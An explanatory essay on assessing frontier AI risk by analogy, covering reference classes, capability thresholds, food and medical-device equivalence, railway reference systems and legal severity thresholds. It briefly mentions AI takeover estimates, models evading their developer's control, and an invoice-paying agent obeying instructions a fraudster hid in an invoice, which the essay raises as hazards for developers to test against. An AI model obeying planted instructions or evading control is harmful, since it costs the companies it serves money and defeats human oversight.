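# Judging new AI capabilities by comparison with known risks

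## What it means to judge a new risk by a known one

Risk assessment usually starts from a record of past harm. Insurers, for example, price a driver's policy using the accident records of many similar drivers. An AI model that has just gained a new ability, such as finding security flaws in software or coaching someone through laboratory work, has no such record. The companies that build these models and the governments that regulate them still have to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. They often do this by comparing the new ability with something people already know how to think about, such as a pandemic, a major cyberattack, a skilled professional or last year's model.

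In May 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement making such a comparison. They wanted the world to give the risk of human extinction from AI the kind of priority that pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies deserve. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a security-studies centre at Stanford University, calls the comparison with a nuclear attack misleadingly simple. Whether that criticism applies depends on what the signatories were claiming, which is fairly unclear from their sentence.

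### The comparison in four steps

To judge a new risk by a known one, someone picks a reference case, meaning a known hazard, event, product or performer, and a measure, such as deaths, money lost or the share of a test passed. They compare the new thing with the reference case on that measure. Then they treat the new thing as society already treats the reference case, for example by licensing or tolerating it. The result is a judgement of risk equivalence, which means that the two risks are alike enough, in the respects that matter, to deserve the same treatment.

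*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how shipping regulators did this. To decide how much benefit to society outweighs the risk of one death, they used aviation as their reference case because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They calculated aviation's benefit per fatality, using company revenue as a proxy for benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Revenue is probably a tolerable proxy for the benefit to ferry passengers, but Koessler and colleagues point out that it would be a poor one for AI because it may not reflect the value of a fundamental scientific advance.

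Carrying over the treatment of a known risk is often difficult. Most safety regulators seem to have set their limits by copying another industry or another country. This has produced something close to agreement on the risk to a single person, with many regulators using a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. They don't agree on accidents that kill a thousand people. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the British authority for transporting dangerous substances accepts such an accident at a likelihood of one in a million per year. The Swiss environment office accepts one in a hundred billion for tunnels and fixed installations. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, and an AI company looking for an "accepted" level of catastrophic risk could cite either.

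### Four claims that sound alike

"This is no worse than X" can mean several different things, and people slide between them without noticing.

Comparing a new risk to a known one can be a claim of equal severity, meaning that the new harm would be about as bad if it happened. The 2023 statement mostly makes this kind of claim. It gives no probability, and two disasters can be equally bad even if one is a thousand times more likely. Claims of equal severity need a common scale, usually deaths or money, and some laws now specify one.

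A comparison can also be a claim about marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a world without the new capability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make such a claim about biological weapons in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They write that terrorists will probably find some use for language models, but that information about bioweapons is already widely available online, so bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. This claim could be true even if the harm from bioterrorism were enormous.

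Choosing the baseline for marginal risk is difficult. Koessler and colleagues ask whether it should include AI systems already on the market, and if so, whether a company may count its own earlier models or only those of its competitors. If a company may also count the models it expects competitors to release, every company can justify behaving recklessly by saying the others will. Marginal risk also needs to be measured in absolute units because, as they warn, percentages can mislead. For example, a 5% rise in deaths from a hypothetical cause that kills a million people a year would mean 50,000 more deaths annually, while the same rise for one that kills ten people a year would mean one more death every two years.

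Another argument is that a new capability resembles something society already accepts. Kapoor and Narayanan argue this way about hacking in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download them, and defenders came to use them as core protection. They suggest that because society absorbed those tools, it should at least ask whether language models call for anything out of the ordinary. The strength of this argument depends on how far the conditions that made the older tools tolerable also hold for language models. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and deeper access to the systems being tested. If either condition stops being true, the precedent loses most of its force.

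The last comparison is the claim that a model is as able as a human expert. This describes what a system can do but not what harm would follow. GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the score is very little evidence of its ability to practise law. Comparison with an expert can also understate what a model can do, because a human expert does one job at a time, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that people's abilities depend on their tools, including AI, so progress in AI can raise the performance of both sides of the comparison. Anyone who reports that a model "matches experts" should therefore say which tools the experts had.

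One of these claims can be true when another is false. A model could match an expert and add almost no risk if a lack of expertise never held attackers back. Even a model that fell well short of an expert could add a lot of risk by giving passable help to people who previously had none.

### Why developers set thresholds on capabilities

Koessler and colleagues define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Some industries limit risk directly. American aviation regulators want failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing a given member of the public, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million.

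A rule of the same form for AI might require that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a stated amount of damage rise by no more than a set number of percentage points. But nobody can estimate that rise reliably. Past incidents provide little data, and many of the harms are rare and very large, the kind for which risk estimates are least reliable. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence about hostile groups, so neither has all the information needed. A limit on estimated risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

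So developers test for abilities instead. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. Companies usually define these thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a framework. A threat model links an ability to a harm by describing who could use the ability to cause which harm, and by what steps.

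Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company, or preferably a regulator, first decide how much risk is acceptable. It then writes threat models and uses them to work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. Testers can check before release whether a model has reached it, but they cannot check a probability of mass death in the same way. Because the risk estimates are unreliable, the researchers want them to inform the choice of threshold but not determine it.

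At the time, companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences. A threat model can also be too lenient. Developers have no history of AI catastrophes to draw on, so they tend to start from a familiar type of catastrophe and add the model at one or two steps. This gives them something definite to test, but it doesn't rule out harm by other routes.

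### The reference class problem

With enough past cases, an analyst can use a comparison to estimate the probability of harm. The analyst assigns the new case to a reference class, meaning a group of past cases, and uses the frequency of harm in that group as the estimate. If 3 of 1,000 cases in the class caused a disaster, the new case gets an estimated 0.3% chance of causing one.

Every case belongs to many classes. Someone estimating the chance that a particular aircraft crashes could count crashes among all aircraft, among aircraft of that make, or among those the same airline flew in the past ten years, and each count gives a different answer. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1876 with the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman who has consumption. The estimate of his chance of living to sixty-one depends on whether he is counted among Englishmen of fifty or among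 consumptives, because the two groups die at different rates. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, later named this the reference class problem.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the difficulty affects more than the definition of probability as a frequency. Philosophers have also defined probability by counting equally possible outcomes, by the logical support that evidence lends a conclusion, by physical tendencies, and by personal degrees of belief, and he argues that versions of all of these have a reference class problem of their own. Personal belief matters most for AI, because a forecaster who says "this is only my subjective estimate" still had to treat the new thing as a member of some class.

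The philosopher James Franklin has proposed a way to choose the reference class. A feature is relevant if the outcome varies with it, and the best class contains every past case that shares all the relevant features of the new one. A house valuer, for example, matches on the number of bathrooms, which affects the price, but not on the owner's eye colour, and still finds plenty of similar houses. When a technology is new in some relevant respect, no past case shares all its relevant features. The analyst has to drop a feature to get any cases at all, and the argument is then over which one to drop.

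### Outside views, for trams and for AI

The method can still work well where good reference classes exist. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that planners tend to be too optimistic because they study the details of their own plan (the "inside view") and neglect how similar plans turned out. The remedy, the "outside view", is to gather similar past projects, find the spread of their outcomes, and place the new project within that spread. Forecasters call this reference class forecasting. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the consultancy COWI turned it into a working procedure, which the British Department for Transport published as official guidance in 2004.

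Its first use in practice was on an Edinburgh tram line. The business case put the cost at £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. In October 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the new guidance and estimated from past projects that the city needed to budget £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for an 80% chance. The line opened in 2014, three years late, having cost £628 million in 2004 prices. The outside view had moved the forecast in the right direction, but the final cost was still 57% above the £400 million figure. Arup had at least partly expected this, because the guidance drew on projects at the point of decision to build, and the tram was at an earlier and riskier stage. The comparison class was slightly wrong, even though there were plenty of past cases and cost is easy to measure.

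People who apply the outside view to AI have far less evidence to work with. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects classes to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong. One class consists of species that met a newly dominant, more intelligent species, as large mammals met humans, and up to 67% of them were driven to extinction. Another consists of things that people have alleged could wipe out humanity, such as asteroids and supernovae, and the chance of their doing so over fifty years is at most 0.056%. Depending on how one weighs and interprets the classes, the resulting chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

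When past inventions are the comparison class, the estimated risk of extinction depends heavily on how they are counted, such as whether dynamite, TNT and nitroglycerine count as three inventions or one. No invention has yet ended humanity, so the observed frequency is zero. To avoid concluding that the chance is exactly zero, Freitas-Groff starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5 / (*n* + 1), which is 5% after nine inventions and 0.5% after ninety-nine. Freitas-Groff's own figures for this class run from 0.61% to 6.33%.

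Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has complained that people say "outside view" to end a conversation. Others call the practice "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other with its own preferred class. Freitas-Groff answers that classes should start the discussion, and that some are clearly better than others. The exercise also shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. People who rely on what humans did to other animals, for example, should worry more. That seems right, and it is useful to anyone who thought the answer was obviously zero. But the top of the range is more than a thousand times the bottom, so it is still a very weak basis for regulation.

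Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject numerical estimates of AI extinction risk, at least for public policy. They place events on a spectrum according to how closely past cases resemble future ones. Coin tosses are at one end. For car accidents, which come next, switching datasets might change an estimate by 20%, a difference insurers can tolerate. Geopolitical events are further along, and human extinction through AI is beyond the far end, because no reference class contains evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They also cite a months-long forecasting tournament from 2022, in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, while the forecasters with the best general track records gave 0.38%. Defenders of such forecasts reply that giving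 a number at least makes people state their expectations clearly. That is a good reason to write the number down, but a weaker reason for a government to act on it.

### Nuclear weapons or electricity?

The argument over which class AI as a whole belongs to has mostly been about nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compared the two in a table. The similarities it listed are that both technologies pose catastrophic risks, have peaceful and violent uses, and set off arms races between great powers. The differences are that AI is general-purpose, decentralised and often openly available, and has not yet caused mass deaths.

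Most of those differences concern how easily the technology can be controlled rather than how bad a catastrophe would be, as Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize in their 2026 essay. Governments could more or less enforce limits on nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no physical bottleneck like that, they argue, since the core techniques are well known and rivals catch up within months. Someone could therefore agree that an AI catastrophe would be as severe as a nuclear one and still conclude that the policies used for nuclear weapons won't work for AI.

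Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies. By "normal" they mean that large effects arrive slowly, through products, habits and institutions, though the technology can still do harm. American factories took nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station to show clear productivity gains from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the factories first. For accidents with AI, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest nuclear power as the better analogy. Its dangers fell on the countries that built it, and many of them turned against it instead of racing ahead.

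Critics object to inferring AI's future from the past. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's gradual effects so far don't prove that it belongs in the same category as earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that lessons from slower technologies will then stop applying. The journalist Derek Thompson, writing in May 2026, found that the normal-technology view fits much of the economic evidence. He disagreed with it on safety, because even AI's developers cannot foresee which dangerous abilities will emerge.

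Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The history of electricity may be a fair guide to how fast AI changes office work but a poor guide to how fast criminals start using it. *AI as Normal Technology* denies that AI risk has any useful reference class, yet it assumes that past technologies are similar enough to show what to expect. These views are compatible if history supplies only patterns and never probabilities, but the paper's forecast of "decades, not years" is numerical and comes from a reference class.

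The choice of class has practical effects. Framings and analogies have repeatedly shaped policy agendas and legal frameworks for new technologies, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. A single tool is easier to classify than "AI" as a whole, which is perhaps too broad to classify usefully.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has built an AI tool that finds and exploits software flaws, and wants to know the chance that releasing it leads to an incident costing a billion dollars. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that 1 in 200 ordinary new hacking tools led to such an incident, compared with 1 in 5 tools that a state's intelligence service built and then lost in a leak. If the new tool belongs with the ordinary ones, the estimate is 0.5%, and the expected loss from billion-dollar incidents is $5 million. If it belongs with the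 leaked state tools, the estimate is 20% and the expected loss is $200 million. The tool is the same in both cases, so the 40-fold difference comes entirely from the choice of comparison group.

Certain facts about the tool would justify one class or the other:

| Fact to establish | Supports "ordinary new tool" | Supports "leaked state-grade tool" |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaws it exploits | Ones that vendors have already fixed | Unknown ones in widely used software |
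| Who can operate it | Skilled specialists | Almost anyone |
| Who gets it first | Defenders, or both sides together | Attackers, with no warning to defenders |
| How far one attack reaches | One target at a time | Many systems without further effort |

The developer can test most of these before release. Other facts matter less than they seem to. Knowing that an AI built the tool doesn't put it in either class, and a high score on a hacking test helps only if the test used well-defended, up-to-date systems.

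Some rows may well point to each class, in which case the developer can weight each class's rate by its probability. At 90% confidence that the tool is ordinary, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.45%, nearly five times the ordinary rate. To keep the estimate under 1%, the developer would have to be more than 97% sure that the tool is ordinary, which is hard to justify from four rows in a table.

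The 1 in 5 figure may also be too high. State tools rarely leak, and harmless leaks attract less attention than disastrous ones, so the list of past cases probably leaves out some harmless ones. If the analyst counted five leaks, one of them disastrous, and missed another fifteen that did no great damage, the true rate is 1 in 20. The gap between the classes then shrinks from 40-fold to 10-fold.

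## Foods, medical devices and railways judged by comparison

Regulators in other fields have judged new products by comparing them with old ones for decades, long enough for people to learn where the method fails. Food regulators compare genetically modified crops with ordinary ones. American device regulators compare a new implant with one already on sale, and this let hip implants with unusually high failure rates reach hundreds of thousands of patients. European railway companies may accept a hazard because a similar system already handles it safely, but they must meet conditions that the American device rule doesn't impose.

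### Substantial equivalence in food

By the early 1990s, companies were preparing to sell food from genetically engineered plants. Governments had no standard way to test a whole food for safety. They had mostly presumed food safe if people had long eaten it, even if it contained natural poisons. Cassava root, for example, is quite toxic unless properly processed. If regulators had required new foods to be free of poisons, many old foods would have failed the test.

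The OECD, an organisation through which industrialised countries coordinate policy, proposed a relative test in *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology* (1993). An assessor finds the closest conventional food, often the unmodified parent plant, and asks whether the new food is "substantially equivalent" to it. The comparison is mostly chemical and covers important nutrients and the poisons that the crop naturally makes, such as alkaloids in potatoes or psoralens in celery. The assessor also considers how people cook the food, how much they eat, and whether infants or people with weak immune systems eat it.

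If the new food is equivalent to the old one, regulators treat it the same way, and the OECD expected no additional safety concerns. If the assessor finds differences, further evaluation focuses on them. If there is no comparable food, the assessor must evaluate the new food's own composition and properties. In 1996 the OECD and two United Nations agencies recognised a middle category of foods that are equivalent except for a defined difference. Most modified crops belong in this category, since they are modified to add a trait.

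One of the OECD's examples is a potato given a plant virus gene that makes it produce the virus's coat protein. People have long eaten naturally infected potatoes containing this protein, and nobody has linked it to poisoning. The modified potato therefore counts as equivalent to an *infected* potato, provided the amounts of protein are not grossly different. The argument covers only the coat protein in the parts of the plant that people eat. The assessor still has to consider whether the modification changed the potato's alkaloids or starch.

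The cowpea shows how such an argument can fail. Cowpeas contain a substance that blocks a digestive enzyme, but people have long eaten them safely because they cook them. A breeder who moves the gene for this substance into another plant can rely on the cowpea's safety record only if people also cook that plant enough to inactivate the substance.

### The dispute over chemical tests

In October 1999 Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer argued in *Nature* that regulators should abandon substantial equivalence and require biological, toxicological and immunological tests as well as chemical ones. They also suspected that the existing system served the agricultural industry more than public health. In *Need for Testing of Bioengineered Foods Debated*, Porter (1999) summarised their argument and the angry response to it.

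Their scientific argument is that chemical similarity is weak evidence of biological safety. Inserting a gene can have side effects elsewhere in the plant, and an assessor who tests only for known poisons will not find an unknown one. Toxicologists have trouble predicting even a single compound's effects on the body from its structure, and the effects of a whole food are much harder to predict.

At a Vienna workshop in 2001, Millstone said he had never wanted every modified food to undergo every conceivable test, but objected to how regulators used the concept of substantial equivalence. Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, published the workshop papers in *Evaluating Substantial Equivalence* (2002). Millstone adopted the Royal Society of Canada's distinction between two meanings of "substantially equivalent". In the first, which the Society called a "decision threshold", assessors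 *assume* that the inserted gene caused no changes beyond its direct effects, show that those effects are harmless, and approve the food. In the second, which it called a "safety standard", assessors *establish* through rigorous analysis that the food poses no more risk than its counterpart, despite all the changes. Millstone accepted the second meaning but thought that regulators were using the first and presenting it as the second.

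He had some evidence that the judgement was loose. The campaign group Friends of the Earth had listed ten decisions on modified rapeseed, maize and potato in which American and European authorities disagreed. A Dutch consultancy, Schenkelaars, found that European applicants supplied inconsistent data even for the same crop, and that there was no minimum list of substances they had to measure. José Domingo, a Spanish toxicologist, searched two large databases in 2000 and found only eight published reports on the toxicology of modified foods. Domingo assumed that companies had done more studies without publishing them, while Millstone suspected that they had not, because nobody required the studies. This evidence shows that two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same crop was equivalent, though not that any approved food was unsafe.

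Steve Taylor, who chaired an international panel on the safety of these foods, replied that the critics had described the procedure wrongly. He said assessors use the comparison to find out which components are new, then test those extensively. The assessment of a soya bean that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate supports this account, since it included a toxicity study of the new protein in mice, a check that the protein breaks down in digestion, and a comparison with known allergens. Whole foods are also harder to test on animals than additives, because researchers cannot feed a rat a hundred times its normal diet as they can feed it a hundred times the normal dose of an additive. A diet of mostly soya would also upset the rat's nutrition whether or not the soya was modified.

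Henry Miller, who had led the biotechnology office of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), accused the critics of a double standard. He argued that breeders bring dozens of new varieties to market each year by cruder methods, such as crossing different species, without anyone asking for such tests. Alex Avery of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, added that the proposed testing could cost tens of millions of dollars and reveal little.

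Miller's reply is a good argument against special tests for modified food alone. It doesn't answer Millstone's main point, because a chemical comparison can miss an unknown poison in a conventionally bred plant too. Taylor and Millstone disagreed partly because Taylor was describing what careful assessors did and Millstone was describing what the rule allowed. On what the rule allowed, the documents support Millstone. As late as 1996, experts convened by the UN's food and health agencies wrote that an equivalent food needed "no further safety consideration". In 2000 a similar group wrote that the concept of equivalence was not a safety assessment in itself, only the starting point for one. This was a real change, and on paper it largely met Millstone's objection.

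Most scientists now consider the modified foods on the market no riskier than conventional ones. Their view is better evidence that the foods are safe than that the method works, because a harmless food would pass even a poor test.

The European Union has since adopted a numerical version of equivalence for some plants. The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) applies from July 2028 to plants whose DNA breeders have edited without adding genes from species that could not cross with them. An edited plant is equivalent to a conventional one if it meets limits such as these:

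- Each targeted substitution or insertion is at most 20 nucleotides (DNA letters) long, though deletions can be any length.
- No protein-coding sequence contains more than three such changes.
- The plant has at most 20 changes for each set of chromosomes, so a potato, which has four sets, could have up to 80.

The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* explains that a plant can go on sale without the risk assessment for genetically modified organisms once an authority has verified that it meets the criteria. Assessors should now rarely disagree about whether a plant qualifies. But the limits mostly measure how much DNA a breeder changed, and a small change can have a large effect. Lawmakers partly addressed this by excluding plants designed to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, however small the edit. Counting changed DNA letters would not reveal the damage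 that both traits can do outside the plant, for example to pollinating insects.

### Medical devices and the chain of predecessors

An American company can put many medical devices on the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. This is the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the company must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. The stricter route, premarket approval, requires evidence about the device itself. That evidence doesn't always include a randomised trial, as the cardiologist Rita Redberg told her university, UCSF (2013).

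The predicate may itself have reached the market because it was similar to an even older device. A company can therefore bring a new device to market at the end of a long chain of comparisons, even if no one tested the earlier devices for safety.

This happened with metal-on-metal hips, artificial joints in which a metal ball turns in a metal socket. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) estimates that more than 500,000 Americans received them, most between 2003 and 2010. The devices had entered the market through the 510(k) route. They turned out to fail more often than hips made of other materials, and one type had a failure rate of nearly 50% at six years.

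In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg studied one such implant, the ASR, which its maker, DePuy, had recalled. They found that its clearance rested on 95 earlier devices. A company could also claim equivalence to *parts* of several earlier devices, so it could defend a new combination even though none of them had the whole design. Ardaugh and colleagues write that many predicate devices have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that doctors have stopped using some of them because of poor clinical results. According to Citeline's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips*, the researchers argued that flaws in the process kept the FDA from noticing how often patients needed repeat surgery.

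This study covers one device, which the researchers picked because it had failed, so it shows what the rule permits but not how often such chains lead to harmful devices. Estimating that requires recall figures. Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA thought the device could cause serious illness or death. They reported in 2011 that 80 of the devices (71%) had come through the 510(k) route and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Because the FDA clears thousands of devices a year by the first route and approves only dozens by the second, a 510(k) device was less likely than an approved one to have a serious recall. That is to be expected, since the stricter route is for the riskiest devices. Still, dozens of devices that could seriously harm or kill people had gone through a process that usually requires no clinical trial.

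In July 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, went further and concluded that the 510(k) route could not test safety and effectiveness as long as its standard was equivalence to an earlier device. Many chains of comparison start with devices that were on sale before the law took effect in 1976, and nobody had systematically assessed those devices. The institute recommended replacing the route with a new system that would make more use of evidence gathered after devices go on sale.

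The FDA disagreed and kept it. It did tighten the rules for particular products. In 2016, for example, it ordered makers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements to apply for premarket approval. In 2023 it proposed guidance advising companies to choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The legal test remains equivalence. A device cannot serve as a predicate if the FDA has taken it off the market or a court has ruled against it, but a device that its maker withdrew voluntarily can generally still be used.

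### Reference systems on European railways

The European Union's common safety method for railways also allows acceptance by comparison. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), as amended in 2015, a company planning a railway change first decides whether the change is significant for safety. It considers the worst credible result of a failure, how new and complex the change is, and whether staff could monitor and undo it. It must also take into account recent changes that it judged insignificant on their own. For a significant change, the company lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard and shows that the risk from each is acceptable.

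It can do this in three ways. It can follow a recognised code of practice, estimate the risk explicitly, or compare the new system with a "reference system" that already controls the hazard. A reference system has to meet four requirements:

1. It has proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval today in the country concerned.
2. It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
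3. It operates under similar operational conditions.
4. It operates under similar environmental conditions.

If the old system meets these conditions, the company may treat the hazards that system covers as acceptable, and it adopts the safety requirements that controlled them. Where the new system differs from the old one, the company must use another method or another reference system to show that the new system is at least as safe. If it can't, it has to add safety measures for the difference.

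Suppose a railway replaces a train's door controls with ones that use cameras to detect passengers in the doorway. The old controls have a long record of keeping doors shut while the train moves. If the new controls keep the same lock and wiring, the railway can rely on that record when judging the risk of doors opening in motion. The record doesn't cover the risk that a camera fails to detect a child's scarf caught in the door, so the railway must assess that hazard separately.

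The device rule and the railway rule both cover differences in technology. The railway rule's main advantage is its first requirement. A railway could not use a design that operators had abandoned because of accidents, since that design would no longer qualify for approval. An assessor independent of the project must also examine how the company applied the method and what it found.

The railway rules still have weaknesses. The company itself judges whether a change is significant, and a change it calls insignificant needs only paperwork, so a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would probably start by calling its change insignificant. The assessor may come from inside the company if they are independent enough, and the company may reject part of the assessor's report as long as it records why.

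### Conditions for a sound comparison

These cases suggest three conditions that someone comparing an AI system with an older product should check.

**The reference has a good safety record.** A product can be familiar or have official clearance without having such a record. The record must also be large enough to reveal the harm in question. If each use independently causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 30,000 uses without harm support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. This method is impractical for very rare disasters. The railway regulation defines a "highly improbable" failure as one that occurs at most once per billion operating hours, and showing that from experience alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

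The record must also cover enough years. Following half a million patients with new hips for two years could not show problems that appear only after six. The formula also works only if future uses resemble past ones, and they don't when people are trying to break the system. A chatbot may answer a million ordinary questions safely and still fail against the first skilled attacker.

**The new system does the same job under the same conditions.** For AI, the conditions include who can use the system, what other software it can control, how many copies run, and which people check its work. A system whose suggestions a programmer reads before running them is a poor reference for one that runs its own code, even if the underlying model is identical, because the first system's safety, like the cowpea's, depended partly on what people did with it.

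**Someone assesses every difference separately, with a test that could reveal the harm.** The measure that established the similarity often won't reveal that harm. Two models with the same score on a general knowledge exam may differ greatly in how readily they help a criminal, just as two plants with the same nutrients may contain different amounts of a poison that nobody measured.

As an example, take a developer that has built an AI agent to pay companies' invoices and wants to compare it with the rule-based payment software it replaces. The old software has run for years without serious losses. Its record covers some of the agent's hazards but not others:

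| Hazard | Does the old record cover it? | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice twice | Yes, if the same duplicate check still runs | Confirm that the agent cannot bypass the check |
| Misreading the amount on a scan | No, because clerks used to type the amounts | Compare the agent's errors with the clerks' |
| Obeying instructions that a fraudster hid in an invoice | No, because the old software never acted on free text | Attack the agent with such invoices before release |
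| Making one mistake at thousands of companies at once | Only if the old software was equally widespread and uniform | Release in stages and cap the payments |

"As safe as the payment software" is a reasonable conclusion for the first row. For the other rows, the developer has to produce new evidence or add safeguards.

The hips also show why the developer should keep the original reference when it updates the agent. If it compares each version only with the last, it can miss how much the agent has changed from the system that had the safety record. The EU's food committee took a similar risk. Dietmar Pettauer of the European Commission told the Vienna workshop that the committee had decided assessors should compare the newest food with an approved novel food, and not necessarily with the traditional one. The railway rule on adding up small changes partly addresses this risk. It also matters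 for the EU's AI rules, because they ease the requirements for models similar to one already judged safe.

Sometimes no reference meets the conditions. A railway company must then use a code of practice or estimate the risk explicitly, and a food assessor must evaluate the new food on its own properties. These alternatives are weaker for AI developers, because their codes of practice are new and, as Koessler and colleagues found, their risk estimates are unreliable. Developers can still test the system directly, limit who uses it and what it can do, and collect a record of its use before they expand it.

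## Putting different harms on one scale of severity

Food and device regulators compared products of the same kind, such as one potato with another or one hip implant with another. A company deciding how carefully to guard an AI model has to compare harms as different as an epidemic, a blackout and a rigged election. Lawmakers and companies usually do this with a severity threshold, the amount of harm above which a risk counts as severe or catastrophic, and they state it in deaths and dollars. The dollar thresholds range from $500 million to hundreds of billions.

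### The thresholds in law and company policy

Two OpenAI documents set different thresholds for severity. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework for the most serious risks, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet OpenAI's legal obligations, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI says the older document reflects its own approach and may therefore define catastrophic risk differently.

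The lower figures come from California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, gives the definition. A risk is catastrophic if a developer's model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in one incident. The model must also do one of three things:

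- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California excludes some risks regardless of their size. It doesn't count risks from a model repeating information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, risks from lawful federal activity, or risks from other software that caused harm without material help from the model. A fall in share prices doesn't count as lost property, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

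California's law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but OpenAI's compliance document mentions only deaths. An attack that killed 20 people and badly injured 300 would therefore exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's. This difference may not matter much in practice, since OpenAI offers its figures as examples of severe harm.

New York now uses California's definition almost word for word. The definition is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final version of the state's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

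An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was broader. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, as Johnson notes in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The legal blog Inside Global Tech lists its "critical harms" as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused in certain ways, along with other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity". That last clause would have required people to judge whether risks were equivalent without a scale for comparing them. Suppose a model helped someone shut down a state's courts for a month. A judge would have had to decide whether that was as bad as $500 million in damage to a power grid. SB 53 has no such clause, so companies know better what to assess, but a court shutdown counts only if it also injures people or destroys property.

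The thresholds also have different consequences. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days (New York allows 72 hours), but it doesn't ban models that pose such risks. Under the Preparedness Framework, a capability that could lead to severe harm can delay a release, and at the highest level OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A lower threshold makes sense for reporting than for stopping work, so anyone who quotes either figure as the definition of catastrophe should also say what it triggers.

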